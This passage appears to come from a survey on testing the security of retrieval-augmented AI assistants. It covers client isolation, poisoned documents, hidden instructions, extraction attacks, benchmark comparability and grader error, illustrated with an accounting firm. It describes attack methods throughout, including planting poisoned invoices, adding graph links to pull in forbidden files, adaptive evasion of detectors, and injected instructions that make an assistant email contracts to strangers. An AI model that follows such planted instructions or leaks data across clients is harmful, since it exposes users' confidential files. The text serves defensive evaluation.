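Systems that use a model to decide on access have the same weakness. *ARBITER* (2025) uses AI to filter by the user's role. According to Liu and colleagues, it decided correctly on 85% of 389 queries and had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple static filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. It was wrong on about 58 queries, though some of these errors may have been refusals of permitted requests. The survey also cites a filter for confidential company data whose recall fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking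 about, so it missed about a quarter of what it should have caught.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that checking a user's identity before retrieval is no longer enough, because permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the text. That is a good reason to add checks on how the assistant uses text the user is allowed to read, but when the user is not allowed to read the text, it is a better reason to keep that text out of the prompt than to add such checks.

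The proof holds only if the labels that define $D_u$ are correct and up to date, and nothing derived from forbidden documents reaches the model by another route. In practice, isolation usually breaks because one of these three conditions is not met.

### Labels, filters and shared indexes

A document's permissions are normally stored in the file system, not in its text, so the software has to copy them to every chunk during ingestion. If 1% of the accounting firm's 1,000 chunks end up with the wrong client's label, the filter will give the wrong clients access to ten chunks, even though it works as designed. A tester who used the same labels to identify leaks would find none. The marker test avoids this because the tester knows who owns the letter. It makes sense to send in a separate letter by each route the firm uses, such as a scan, an email attachment and a spreadsheet, because some routes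 may lose the label.

The filter also has to be in the right place. *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes AC-RAG, a system that searches all documents, looks up the results in a permissions database and passes only the permitted ones to the model. The test used 40 patient profiles written by GPT-4. One user could read all of them and another only three. When the restricted user asked about the symptoms of two patients, only one of whom they had access to, the assistant described that patient's symptoms and referred the user to somebody else for the other's.

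Chen and colleagues report that further random questions also produced answers in line with the permissions, but they give neither the number of questions nor a leak rate. Their numerical results measure answer quality, with relevance scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. AC-RAG therefore shows that the design can work, but not how often it fails.

One of its refusals also shows why the property has to cover more than text. When a user asks for a treatment plan they aren't allowed to see, the assistant replies that it has no access and names a user who does. If it gives this reply only when the file exists, the user learns that the file exists. At the accounting firm, "Please ask the senior partner about Client A's insolvency notice" would do as much damage as a successful membership inference attack. The tester can check for this leak by deleting the notice and asking again. If the reply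 stays the same, the user can't tell from it whether the notice exists.

Filtering after the search also lets documents a client isn't allowed to read affect that client's answers, even when the filter makes no mistakes. Suppose the search retrieves 20 chunks for a question from Client B, and 14 of them belong to Client A. The filter removes those 14, so Client B gets an answer based on six chunks. Without Client A's files, it would have been based on 20, and would probably have been better. This doesn't happen if the database selects Client B's chunks before ranking them.

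Liu and colleagues also consider late checks far riskier than early ones. They cite a study in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. The share of answers that revealed any of that context may be much lower, but every component between the search and the filter handles the forbidden text and could log it or pass it on.

A shared index can violate isolation even if the filter comes first. Keyword search usually gives rare words more weight, and software often measures that rarity across the whole index, so Client A's letter can slightly reorder Client B's results. This violates the definition but is mostly harmless, and a contract could explicitly allow it. Separate indexes for each client prevent it and remove the risk that a developer forgets the filter in a query, but the firm has to run and update more indexes.

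*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes a newer approach that builds permissions into the embeddings. Trans-RAG, for example, transforms embeddings differently for each access policy, so that questions can still be compared with documents under the same policy but are separated from the rest. This makes the search less dependent on labels. However, a top-$k$ search returns $k$ chunks even when they match poorly. If a new client has 12 chunks in a shared store and the system retrieves 20, the other eight must come from someone else's files unless the system also requires a minimum score or keeps a filter.

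### Caches, memory and revoked rights

Many applications save money by storing answers and reusing them when a similar question comes in. If the cache matches questions without checking who asked them, Client B can receive an answer written for Client A. The search and its filter don't run when the answer comes from the cache, so they can't prevent this. The marker test will find the leak only if the tester asks the question as Client A and then as Client B, without resetting the system in between.

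Conversation memory can leak information in a similar way. An accountant may ask about the price of Client A's warehouse and later have the assistant draft a letter to Client B. If the assistant keeps notes on earlier conversations, the price could end up in the letter. The accountant is allowed to read both clients' files, so a test based on the accountant's permissions would find nothing wrong. For drafts that leave the firm, the tester should treat the recipient as the user.

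Permissions also change. If the assistant copies them from the firm's file server once a night, an employee who loses access at nine in the morning can keep getting answers from the files until the next copy. Ammann and colleagues note that limiting access requires an authentication system that defines and enforces permissions for each user and document. The assistant's copy of those permissions has to stay current. To measure the delay, the tester can revoke a user's access to the letter, ask about it every minute, and record when the marker stops appearing. The longest delay in 50 repetitions is more useful than the average, because one slow update is enough for a leak.

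The same test works for deleted files, but only for copies that the assistant can still search. *Ghost Vectors*, a study cited by Liu and colleagues, found that embeddings marked as deleted remain in a common type of index until somebody rebuilds it. An attacker who obtains the index can reconstruct text from them. Regularly changing the encryption keys reduced the measured overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 0.207 to zero. The assistant would never mention a deleted document that it can no longer search, so the tester has to inspect the index itself.

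### Links in a graph store

Some systems combine the search with a knowledge graph, a network that links people, companies and documents. The system finds chunks by meaning, picks out the names in them, then follows the links from those names and adds what it finds to the prompt. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents. But suppose a bank called Northgate lends to both of the accounting firm's clients. When Client B asks about Northgate's fees, the search correctly returns only Client B's letters. The system then follows the links from Northgate and adds Client A's loan agreement to the prompt.

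In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) measured isolation failures mainly by Retrieval Pivot Risk, the share of questions for which the prompt contains at least one item the user is not allowed to see.

| Collection | Divided into | Search by meaning only | With graph, no check on links | With graph, check at every link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents | 4 organisations | 0% | 95% | 0% |
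| 50,000 Enron emails | 5 departments | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
| 887 sections of US companies' annual reports | 4 sectors | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

All three semantic searches filtered by owner before ranking, and none of them leaked. The leaks occurred when the systems followed links without checking the owner again. Ordinary questions that led to a shared name were enough to cause them, without an attacker. The differences between the collections reflect how many names the groups share. An accounting firm whose clients use the same banks and tax offices may well have results closer to the first row than to the last.

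An attacker can add links where none exist. In one of Thornton's attacks, a user with an ordinary account plants 15 chunks that mention names from both organisations, and the software that builds the graph connects them. Checking the user's rights at every link stopped all of Thornton's attacks and added hardly any delay.

Thornton also reports that adding the graph increased leakage by a factor of 160 to 194. The search without a graph leaked nothing, so Thornton divided by 0.1 instead of zero. The factor therefore means that about 16 to 19 forbidden items reached the average prompt, out of roughly 110 items in total. Dividing by 0.01 would have made the factor ten times larger, so Thornton uses the absolute increase as the main measure.

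A system can score zero on this measure and still leak information between customers. Thornton doesn't count shared names such as Northgate as leaks because they belong to no single organisation. But the prompt lists each name with up to three of its relations. If one of those relations is "lends to Client A", Client B could learn about the loan without raising the score. A paired marker test would detect this, provided the marker letter creates a new relation. The score also includes items from the user's own organisation that are above the user's clearance, so it combines leaks between customers with leaks inside one customer.

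Checking every link still depends on correct labels. Thornton found no leakage with up to 5% of them wrong, but Liu and colleagues, who cite Thornton's work, describe graph defences as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong. The two accounts conflict only at 5%, and under either one the firm still has to find out how many of its own labels are wrong.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 marker tests and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

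$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%. A service that answers a million questions a month would leak about 1,000 times a month at that rate, and the tests couldn't rule that out.

| Tests without a leak | 95% upper bound | Leaks per million questions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
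| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is the highest leak rate consistent with the test result at this level of confidence, and the true rate may be zero. It applies only to questions like those in the test. If all the test questions are aimed at the marker, but only one in 100 real questions comes that close to another client's files and the rest can't leak, the figure of 1,000 leaks falls to about ten.

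In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that row-level security, a rule inside the database that hides other tenants' records from every query, reduced leakage from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. But 0.2% of 1,000 is only two leaks, and a system with a 0.2% leak rate would show no leaks in 1,000 queries 14% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the rule helped. The better reason to trust the rule is that an auditor can read it and see that it applies to every query.

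The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which isolation tests rarely are. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions about each of 30 letters, a fault that strips the labels from scanned files will affect every question about a scanned letter and none about the others. For such faults, the sample is only 30 letters, and the upper bound is 9.5% of letters. If a filter in code enforces isolation, repeating a question adds almost no information because the filter will do the same thing again. The tester learns more by varying the type of file, the upload route, the user's role and the order of events. Repetition does help if isolation depends on the model's refusals, because the model may refuse 500 times and then comply.

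The two methods therefore work best together. The auditor inspects the code to rule out whole classes of leaks, and the tester uses markers to find routes the auditor didn't know about, such as a forgotten cache.

### Existing tests

Xu and colleagues describe 15 evaluation studies, none of which appears to focus mainly on testing permissions or the separation of tenants. They searched five scholarly databases for work published up to April 2026, and their search terms included "access control" and "unauthorized". However, they included only a representative selection of the eligible studies, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside their list.

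The literature does contain tests that researchers built for their own defences. In 26 of the 118 papers surveyed by Liu and colleagues, the main measure is whether the system blocks access to restricted documents or refuses to answer from them, and 96% of those 26 report an improvement. Only 16 of the 118 consider an attacker who is an authorised user, such as a member of Client B's staff. Liu and colleagues have some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 papers, because researchers nearly always test their own defences against attacks they implemented themselves.

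The setup in *Securing the Agent* (2026) is close to one that another tester could reuse. It has three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and the topics deliberately overlap between tenants. Each version of the system is tested with 300 permitted questions, 300 attempts to get at another tenant's documents and 90 prompt injections. The versions differ in whether they check permissions and whether they run on the client or the server.

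The measured leakage rate depends on which calls are counted. The Cross-Tenant Leakage Rate is the share of the 300 cross-tenant attempts that return at least one forbidden chunk. The Authorization Violation Rate is the share of all calls to the system that return forbidden data, so its denominator also includes the permitted questions and the injections. If every cross-tenant attempt succeeded and nothing else leaked, the first rate would be 100% and the second would be 43%, assuming one call per question.

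## Why existing scores cannot be compared, and what a common protocol would fix

Suppose two vendors send the accounting firm their results for poisoned documents. Vendor A reports that planted documents changed 20% of its assistant's answers, and Vendor B reports 35%. According to the small print, A's tester planted one document per question and B's tester planted five. The firm asks each vendor to repeat the test with the other's budget. (All the figures are invented, and the published ones are in bold.)

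| | One document per question | Five documents per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | **20%** | 60% |
| Vendor B | 12% | **35%** |

B's product is safer at both budgets and looked worse only because B's tester planted more documents. If buyers compare headline figures, vendors have a reason to test against a weak attacker.

Testing systems with equal budgets may still not rank them. If B had scored 25% with one document, A would be the better choice against a supplier who can get one invoice into the store, and B would be better against a supplier who can get in five. The firm would then have to decide which supplier it is more worried about. Results can depend this much on the budget. One detector in the study by Dahal and Xiong caught nearly every attack that used one planted passage and none that used five.

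The evaluations differ in more than the number of documents. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) compared 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. Eight verifiably used passages built like those of PoisonedRAG, with the target question copied into the text. Five used passages that stood out by their length or repetition, two used neither kind, and the publications for the other six don't give enough detail to tell. The number of target questions per dataset ranged from 33 to 12,576.

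Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the copied question from each of PoisonedRAG's own passages, and the search still retrieved 93% of them for their targets. But RAGuard, a published filter that they re-implemented, missed 76% of the poisoned passages, up from 19% when the question was included. Two laboratories could therefore test the same filter against what both call PoisonedRAG and report miss rates that differ fourfold.

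Twelve of the 21 evaluations also don't report how many harmless documents the defence discards at the setting it would use in practice. Without that figure, the share of poison it catches means little, because a filter can catch more poison by discarding more of everything. Kumar and Sahaym ran several defences on the same data and found that the share of harmless documents discarded ranged from 0.3% for a perplexity filter to 42% for a check for contradictions between passages. These rates come from a single preprint, and some of the defences were re-implemented, so the originals may behave differently. The counts of what the 21 evaluations reported are easier for others to check.

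### Four measures without a common scale

Even identical budgets would not make every result comparable. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with published figures. PoisonedRAG has an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%. Topic-FlipRAG, which shifts the stance of answers on a topic, scored 0.49 against the model Qwen2.5. RobustRAG reached a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on one set of questions and 31% to 38% on another. These three measures, and the share of a document store that an extraction attack recovers, all appear to run from 0 to 1, but they count different things.

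An ASR counts the questions on which the attacker got the chosen result, while a stance shift measures how far the answers moved on average. On the accounting firm's scale from −1 to +1, a shift of half a point could mean that every answer became half a point more negative, or that a quarter of the answers went from +1 to −1 and the rest stayed the same. The first case has four times as many manipulated answers as the second.

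Certified accuracy is a proven minimum rather than a measurement, and higher values are better. If a system's certified accuracy is 60%, its ASR on the same questions can't exceed 40% as long as the attacker stays within the certificate's limit. The ASR could be zero, because the remaining 40% of questions include some that the system answers wrongly without any attack and some that it answers correctly but without a proof.

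A recovered fraction counts chunks rather than questions, and it grows with every query the attacker sends. Recovering 5% of the firm's store therefore can't be converted into an equivalent number of wrong VAT deadlines. Even studies of confidentiality can't be compared with each other. Xu and colleagues point out that some report how well an attacker guesses membership, others how much text the attacker extracts word for word, and others how many personal details appear in the answers.

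### The coverage map and its limits

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 135 studies, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defences and 15 evaluations. Most of the attacks (42) start by planting content in the store, but only four defences protect the store itself, for example by checking where a document came from or tracing a bad answer back to it. Of the other defences, 12 act during retrieval, 21 act on the passages already retrieved, and 19 control access or limit disclosure.

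Twelve of the 15 evaluation studies are reusable benchmarks. Only two of those, the extraction benchmark by Qi and colleagues and MedPriv-Bench, mainly measure confidentiality. The extraction benchmark is also the only evaluation study centred on aggregate attacks, although PoisonArena partly covers them by trying its attacks on reworded questions. Several benchmarks compare multiple defences, but each uses its own rules. Xu and colleagues found no shared harness that lets a tester plug in any defence and run a standard set of attacks against it. They also found that few researchers test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

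The map draws on a search of arXiv, the ACL Anthology, OpenReview, Semantic Scholar and DBLP for work that first appeared between May 2020 and April 2026 and had at least one RAG term and one security term in its title or abstract (DBLP allowed only title searches). The search returned 17,256 records, or 8,262 after duplicates were merged and records that couldn't be screened were dropped. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, screened the abstracts and then the full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these and added three more by following citations.

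The proportions in the map apply only to the works the experts selected. They kept about a quarter of the eligible works and preferred those that added something distinct, so they could easily have left out a second benchmark of a familiar kind. "One evaluation study in 15" is therefore not an estimate for the whole field, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading their counts as exact measurements. The selection is less likely to have affected the finding that no shared harness exists, because such a harness would have been distinctive enough to include.

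The search missed three works that were later added by hand, including BIPIA, the best-known benchmark for hidden instructions, and the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues that introduced the attack. It probably missed them because research on hidden instructions often doesn't use the term RAG. It may have missed other tests for the same reason, so the coverage of hidden instructions is likely the least complete part of the map.

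Researchers disagree about what counts as a benchmark. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists PoisonedRAG and BadRAG as adversarial benchmarks alongside SafeRAG, whereas Xu and colleagues class both as attacks. The distinction matters because an attack comes with code for planting passages but usually without rules for the defender, such as how many harmless documents a filter may discard.

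### The proposed protocol

Xu and colleagues divide a RAG system into six stages, from external sources to response and remediation, and propose a test harness with an attachment point at each one. Testers attach each attack at the surface it exploits and each defence at the layer it protects. To test a filter for poisoned invoices, the accounting firm's tester would feed one in at the first stage, record the retrieved chunks, the final prompt and the answer, then repeat the run with the filter added at the retrieval stage. Since nothing else has changed, any consistent difference comes from the filter. Another laboratory could test a rival filter at the same point.

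The tester reports each result in one of six cells, according to the attacker's objective and whether the attacker chose the target in advance.

| Objective | Fixed target | Aggregate target | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The deadline in one VAT question | The stance of all answers about Client B's solvency | Success at the ordinary task and integrity under attack |
| Availability | Refusal of one particular question | Refusal of any question about Client A's payroll | Refusals or failures, and the resources used |
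| Confidentiality | Whether one letter is in the store | As many of the 1,000 chunks as possible | Membership or leakage, the recovered fraction and the number of queries |

A complete set of defences, in their terms, has an explicit control for each of the four attack surfaces. The tester then tries to defeat each control separately, acting as an adaptive attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as passwords and keys. Kumar and Sahaym's results with their own detector suggest why the attacker needs to be adaptive. An attacker who knew how the detector worked got 97.7% of the poisoned documents past it, and they decided not to recommend it as a defence.

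Testing each control separately can miss failures that involve several controls. EchoLeak, for example, succeeded only because it got past several protections in turn. Xu and colleagues recognise that failures can spread from one stage to the next and want a harness that can trace them, but their minimum requirements cover each control only on its own. The firm should add at least one run with every control switched on and an attacker who tries to get through all of them.

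The protocol is only a specification. Xu and colleagues have published their screening records and a labelled list of papers, but there is no harness to download and run. The protocol's card must include a budget for each attack surface, but the specification leaves the most contentious numbers open, such as how many documents or queries each budget should allow. It also doesn't specify a dataset or set a pass mark. Two laboratories could both follow it and still get results that can't be compared, although a reader would at least see why.

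Limited access is another obstacle to comparison. A research system can expose all six stages, but a company that buys a finished assistant may only be able to upload files and ask questions. It can still measure the final effect of an attack, but if the attack fails, it can't tell whether the search or the model stopped it unless the vendor provides logs.

Dahal and Xiong have since released something closer to a working harness, which developers can install and use to test any defence against poisoning. It saves every answer, so another group can rescore the answers without repeating the experiment. It covers only poisoning, but it shows that part of the specification is practical to build.

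### A card for the accounting firm's assistant

Xu and colleagues want every result to come with a short card. It would list the attack surface, defence layer, objective, type of target, the attacker's knowledge and access, and the budget. It would also give the system's configuration, the assumptions, whether the attacker was adaptive, and the utility, latency and uncertainty. The next table shows two completed cards for the accounting firm. All the numbers are illustrative, and the last line is an addition to their list.

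| | Poisoned invoices | Bulk copying |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | The store, before retrieval | Questions to the assistant |
| Defence layer | Retrieval: a filter on the chunks found | After retrieval: a filter on answers that copy a chunk |
| Objective and target | Integrity, 400 fixed questions | Confidentiality, aggregate |
| Knowledge and access | Knows each question's topic, uploads as a supplier | Has a stolen accountant's login, sees only the answers |
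| Budget | 1 document per question, then 5 | 200 questions, then 1,000 |
| System | 1,000 chunks, 20 retrieved, stated versions of model and search | The same |
| Assumptions | Only one supplier is dishonest | Nobody notices and closes the account |
| Adaptive attacker | Yes, knows how the filter works | Yes, asks for paraphrases |
| Result | 16 false answers endorsed (4%), then 44 (11%) | 90 chunks recovered (9%), then 240 (24%) |
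| Uncertainty | 2.5% to 6.4%, then 8.3% to 14.4% | 7% to 12%, then 20% to 29%, over five runs |
| Accuracy, defence off and on | 90% and 88% | 90% and 89% |
| Added delay per answer | 0.3 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Scorer | A model, with people checking 100 answers | The share of each chunk's facts that the answers reveal |

The budget line prevents the mistake described at the start of this section. A vendor could truthfully advertise only "4% against an adaptive attacker", but the card also shows 11% with five documents. The card also keeps the firm from reading the 4% and the 9% as a ranking, since its columns describe different attackers with different goals.

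At 4%, the product seems to meet the firm's 5% clause, but the uncertainty line shows that the true rate could be as high as 6.4%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5%, the tester would have to find no more than 11 false answers among the 400.

The scorer belongs on the card because different scorers can rank the same defences differently, and because the scorer is itself a source of error. When Dahal and Xiong checked their language-model judge against human readers, the two agreed in 64 of 95 cases on whether an answer endorsed the false claim. In most of the disagreements, the judge had marked the answer as uncertain. The judge and the readers agreed in only 50 of 98 cases on whether an answer was correct.

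The utility line may therefore be harder to fill in than the attack line. Dahal and Xiong also used the judge to check whether their adaptation of TrustRAG still gave correct answers when nobody was attacking. The verdict was uncertain for 147 of 200 answers on one dataset and 139 of 200 on the other. They concluded that the defence's effect on ordinary answers remains unresolved. A tester in that position should write "unknown" on the card instead of a percentage based on the few clear cases.

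### One score, several scores or a pass mark

A firm with four risks and two budgets for each would receive at least eight results per product, and it is easy to see why a buyer would prefer one number. Suppose a laboratory converts every result into points out of 100, where more is better:

| | Poisoning | Hidden instructions | Extraction | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 99 | 99 | 99 | 70 | 91.75 |
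| Assistant B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Assistant A has the higher average, but no accounting firm should buy a product that does so badly at keeping clients apart. The laboratory could give isolation more weight. If $w$ is the weight of isolation and the other three share the rest equally, A stays ahead as long as

$$99(1 - w) + 70w > 90, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \frac{9}{29} \approx 0.31$$

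A scores higher than B when the four weights are equal and $w$ is 0.25, but B scores higher when $w$ is 0.35. The right weight depends on how much worse a disclosure is than a wrong deadline, which no experiment can determine. A publisher with a single public collection might reasonably set $w$ to zero.

A combined score can also reward a defence for doing harm. Dahal and Xiong define one that measures how much a defence reduces the effect of poisoning:

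$$\Gamma = (r_{p0} - r_{c0}) - (r_{p1} - r_{c1})$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that contain the attacker's text, $p$ and $c$ stand for a poisoned and a clean store, and 0 and 1 for the defence off and on. In Dahal and Xiong's test on HotpotQA with one planted passage, the attacker's text appeared in 60% of answers from the poisoned store and 17% from the clean one, so poisoning added 43 points. With TrustRAG on, the figures were 60% and 29%, so poisoning added 31 points. The defence left the 60% unchanged and only made the attacker's text more common when nobody was attacking. (Some of those answers may have mentioned the text only to reject it.) The score is still +12, which looks like an improvement, so Dahal and Xiong report it together with its parts.

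Separate scores avoid both problems, but they leave the buyer to decide how much each score matters, and the buyer may know less about that than the laboratory does. They also let a vendor highlight its best result. One remedy is to require vendors to publish all the results or none.

A minimum threshold for each risk stops a good result in one area from making up for a bad one in another. If the laboratory set the threshold at 85 points, Assistant A would fail because of its isolation score. But every product above the threshold looks the same, so a vendor with 86 points has no reason to aim for 99. The threshold also has to allow for measurement error, as the firm's 5% clause shows.

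The accounting firm should combine thresholds with separate scores. It can reject any product in which one client's marker ever appears in another client's answers, set limits for poisoning and leakage, and compare the remaining products on their full cards. An overall score might help a newcomer make a shortlist, if the laboratory publishes the weights and lets readers change them.

### Harmful answers are a different test

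Some evaluation suites for RAG put security tests next to tests for factual accuracy, bias, offensive language and overconfidence. This helps developers find faults, but it worsens the problem of a single score, because a product that leaks contracts could offset that failure by doing well on the offensive language tests.

Tests for security and tests for harmful output are the easiest to confuse. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) test whether a model gives dangerous information, for instance about explosives or fraud, to a user who asks for it. The full benchmark has 987 such questions, and they used a balanced set of 346. They put each question to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't contain it, and with random harmless articles.

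All five models gave the correct harmful answer far more often when an article contained it. The rate rose from 26% to 91% for Ministral-3-8B and from 10% to 41% for Phi-4-14B. A refusal in a chat without documents is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave in a RAG system. Random articles made every model safer than it was without documents, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B was the only model that clearly gave harmful answers more often with articles on the same topic than without documents.

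These are useful findings about a risk that retrieval makes worse, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an outsider can attack the system. In the benchmark, the person asking the question wants the harmful answer, while in a security test that person is often the victim. A model could refuse every question about explosives and still repeat a false VAT deadline or disclose Client B's loan agreement, or it could keep both clients' files perfectly separate and still explain how to commit fraud. The two kinds of test overlap when an attacker plants the dangerous article, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser mention as one way to read their results.

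RAG-Safety-Bench also supplies the articles directly, so that a poor search can't make a model look safe. This is a good way to study models, but it leaves out the retrieval stage that a common security protocol would have to include. The models are small, each was tested only once, and two of the three pairs of automatic harm judges agreed only moderately. Indira Saravanan and Fraser report that models that were better at ordinary questions gave fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), but with only five models, that could easily be chance.

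### Who uses the existing tests

A test becomes common when other people run it unchanged, but RAG research has given little attention to security tests of any kind. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviewed 128 highly cited papers published up to May 2025 and found that security was the main subject of five (3.9%). The review required at least 30 citations, or 15 for papers from 2025, which tends to exclude work from a young field, so the share may well be higher today.

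The PoisonedRAG attack is the closest thing RAG security has to a shared test. Kumar and Sahaym found eight evaluations that use passages with a copy of the question, as PoisonedRAG does, and three of these released code in which the line that copies the question is unchanged. Other groups have therefore reused the attack, but without a common set of rules for the defender.

The purpose-built benchmarks have not spread in the same way. The RAG Security Bench is itself one of the 21 evaluations, and Kumar and Sahaym don't list it or SafeRAG as the source of the poisoned passages in any of the other 20, some of which are older than both. Researchers do cite the two benchmarks, but a citation doesn't show that they ran the tests. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, for example, describes both as related work. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented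 Generation*, a review of 152 papers, collects datasets, standards and evaluation frameworks in one place as a step toward a unified benchmark. This makes the tests easier to find, but two groups that pick the same dataset still have to agree on what kind of attacker to assume.

These reviews cover research papers, so they don't measure how often the same tests appear in vendors' security reports or in the system cards AI companies publish with new models. A buyer considering a particular product can ask the vendor which attack code it ran, what it changed, and whether an outside tester may rescore the saved answers.

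## Why a test result can mislead or go out of date

Suppose the accounting firm's vendor used its own demonstration files to test its assistant against poisoned invoices in March, and put a result of 4% on the card. By September the vendor has switched to another language model, and the firm has loaded its own documents and connected the assistant to its email. The 4% was correct for the system the vendor tested, but the firm doesn't run that system.

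### A model, a product and a deployment

The model writes the answers. The product the vendor sells adds search, filters and standing instructions to the model. The deployment is the product as the accounting firm runs it, with the firm's 1,000 chunks, permission labels and connections to other software.

A model's test result doesn't reliably apply to a product that uses the model. In tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of five models when the prompt contained no documents. It was the least safe when the prompt included articles on the topic of the question, whether or not they held the answer. Phi-4-14B was the safest throughout. The benchmark measures harmful answers, not security, but security scores may shift in the same way.

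A product's test result only partly applies to a deployment. If the vendor's model and instructions stay the same, the steering rate may be similar at the accounting firm, but the retrieval rate will probably differ because the firm's documents will be different. An isolation result transfers least well, because it depends on labels that the firm's own upload routes produce and that the vendor's laboratory tests cannot check.

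A certificate therefore has to state whether it covers the product or a deployment. A product certificate could cover what the vendor controls, for instance that every search applies the client filter in a stated configuration. A deployment certificate could also cover the labels, but it would be valid for only one customer, who would have to pay for all of it. It seems sensible for the vendor to pay for a full test of the product and for the customer to run a short acceptance test of its own installation, with a few marker letters for each upload route and a few dozen planted documents.

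### Changes that call for a retest

The table lists six changes that can invalidate a test result, with the measured effect where one exists. The figures come from experiments described in earlier sections, except in the chunking row.

| Change | Measured effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One extraction attack scored 83% with GPT-5.1 and 7% with DeepSeek-V3 | Steering, hidden instructions, leakage |
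| Embedding model or search method | A new way of comparing embeddings moved one poisoning attack from 0% to 97% | Poisoning, extraction |
| Chunking | The best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept about 71% of its similarity score at a chunk size of 512 and 32% at 128 | Poisoning and hidden instructions, with full-length files |
| Documents | Five added correct texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 11% | Poisoning, above all the retrieval rate |
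| Access rules | Without a check at each link, a graph search exposed forbidden items on 95% of questions instead of none | Isolation |
| Tools | Unknown | Hidden instructions, through to their effect |

These are large effects from individual experiments, and most changes will matter less. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, give a better idea of the average. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three search methods, three retrieval depths, two chunk sizes, two overlaps, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, and two language models. The chance that a poisoned text reached the prompt fell by 17 percentage points when graph search replaced keyword search, and by 4 points when embedding search did. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised it by 9 points.

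Pereira and colleagues did not find chunk size among the five strongest influences on any of their three retrieval measures, which seems to contradict the figures from Nie and colleagues in the table. The results probably differ because Pereira and colleagues planted single paragraphs, which would usually fit whole into a chunk of either 512 or 768 tokens. Their result therefore doesn't justify skipping the retest with full-length files.

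A firm that repeats only the search test after changing the search saves money but may misjudge whether attacks will succeed. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped four embedding models and kept everything else the same. Attack success did not rise and fall with the share of questions for which a poisoned text came first in the results. Pereira and colleagues also found that the choice of language model and the mix of databases had a major impact on whether the attack succeeded. They attribute the vulnerability to the interaction of the parts, so after several small changes the firm should test the whole system once instead of adding up separate effects.

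Pereira and colleagues didn't vary access rules or tools, so the case for retesting after adding a tool rests on reasoning rather than on their results. If the firm gives the assistant permission to send email, a hidden instruction that could previously only spoil a reply can now make the assistant send a contract to a stranger, even if the model follows such instructions no more often than before.

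The firm's documents change every day, and nobody can repeat a full test after each upload. The firm could run the full test only when there is a new client or a new upload route, or when the store has grown by, say, a fifth, and run 20 marker questions every night. With hosted products, the nightly run would also help detect a change of model, which a vendor may make without the customer noticing. The contract should still require notice of such changes, because 20 questions will reveal only large ones.

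### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the system hasn't changed, and a tester tries 1,000 attacks, of which 20 succeed, a rate of 2%. An automatic grader catches 95% of the successes, which is 19, but also wrongly flags 3% of the 980 failures as successes, or about 29. The test report then shows 48 successful attacks, a rate of 4.8%, even though about 29 of them failed.

Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $q_1$ the share of real successes that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of failures that it correctly passes over (its specificity). The measured rate $p$ is on average

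$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta) = 0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.98 = 0.0484$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0484 + 0.97 - 1}{0.97 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

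Without the correction, a product with a true rate of 2.5% would score 5.3% and fail the firm's 5% clause. Good products would also look more alike. True rates of 1% and 3% become 3.9% and 5.8%, so a threefold difference looks like a 1.5-fold difference. With this grader, any true rate above 37.5% comes out too low instead of too high, which makes the benefit of a strong defence look smaller than it is.

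The tester usually doesn't know the grader's error rates, so people must label a sample of answers to estimate them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. If people label 100 successful attacks and 100 failed ones, the interval in the example runs from 0% to about 5.3%, so the test can't show that the product meets the clause, even though the best estimate is 2%. If they label 1,000 failed attacks instead of 100, it runs from about 0.2% to 4.0%. Extra labels are most useful on failed attacks because, when few attacks succeed, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the grader's false-alarm rate.

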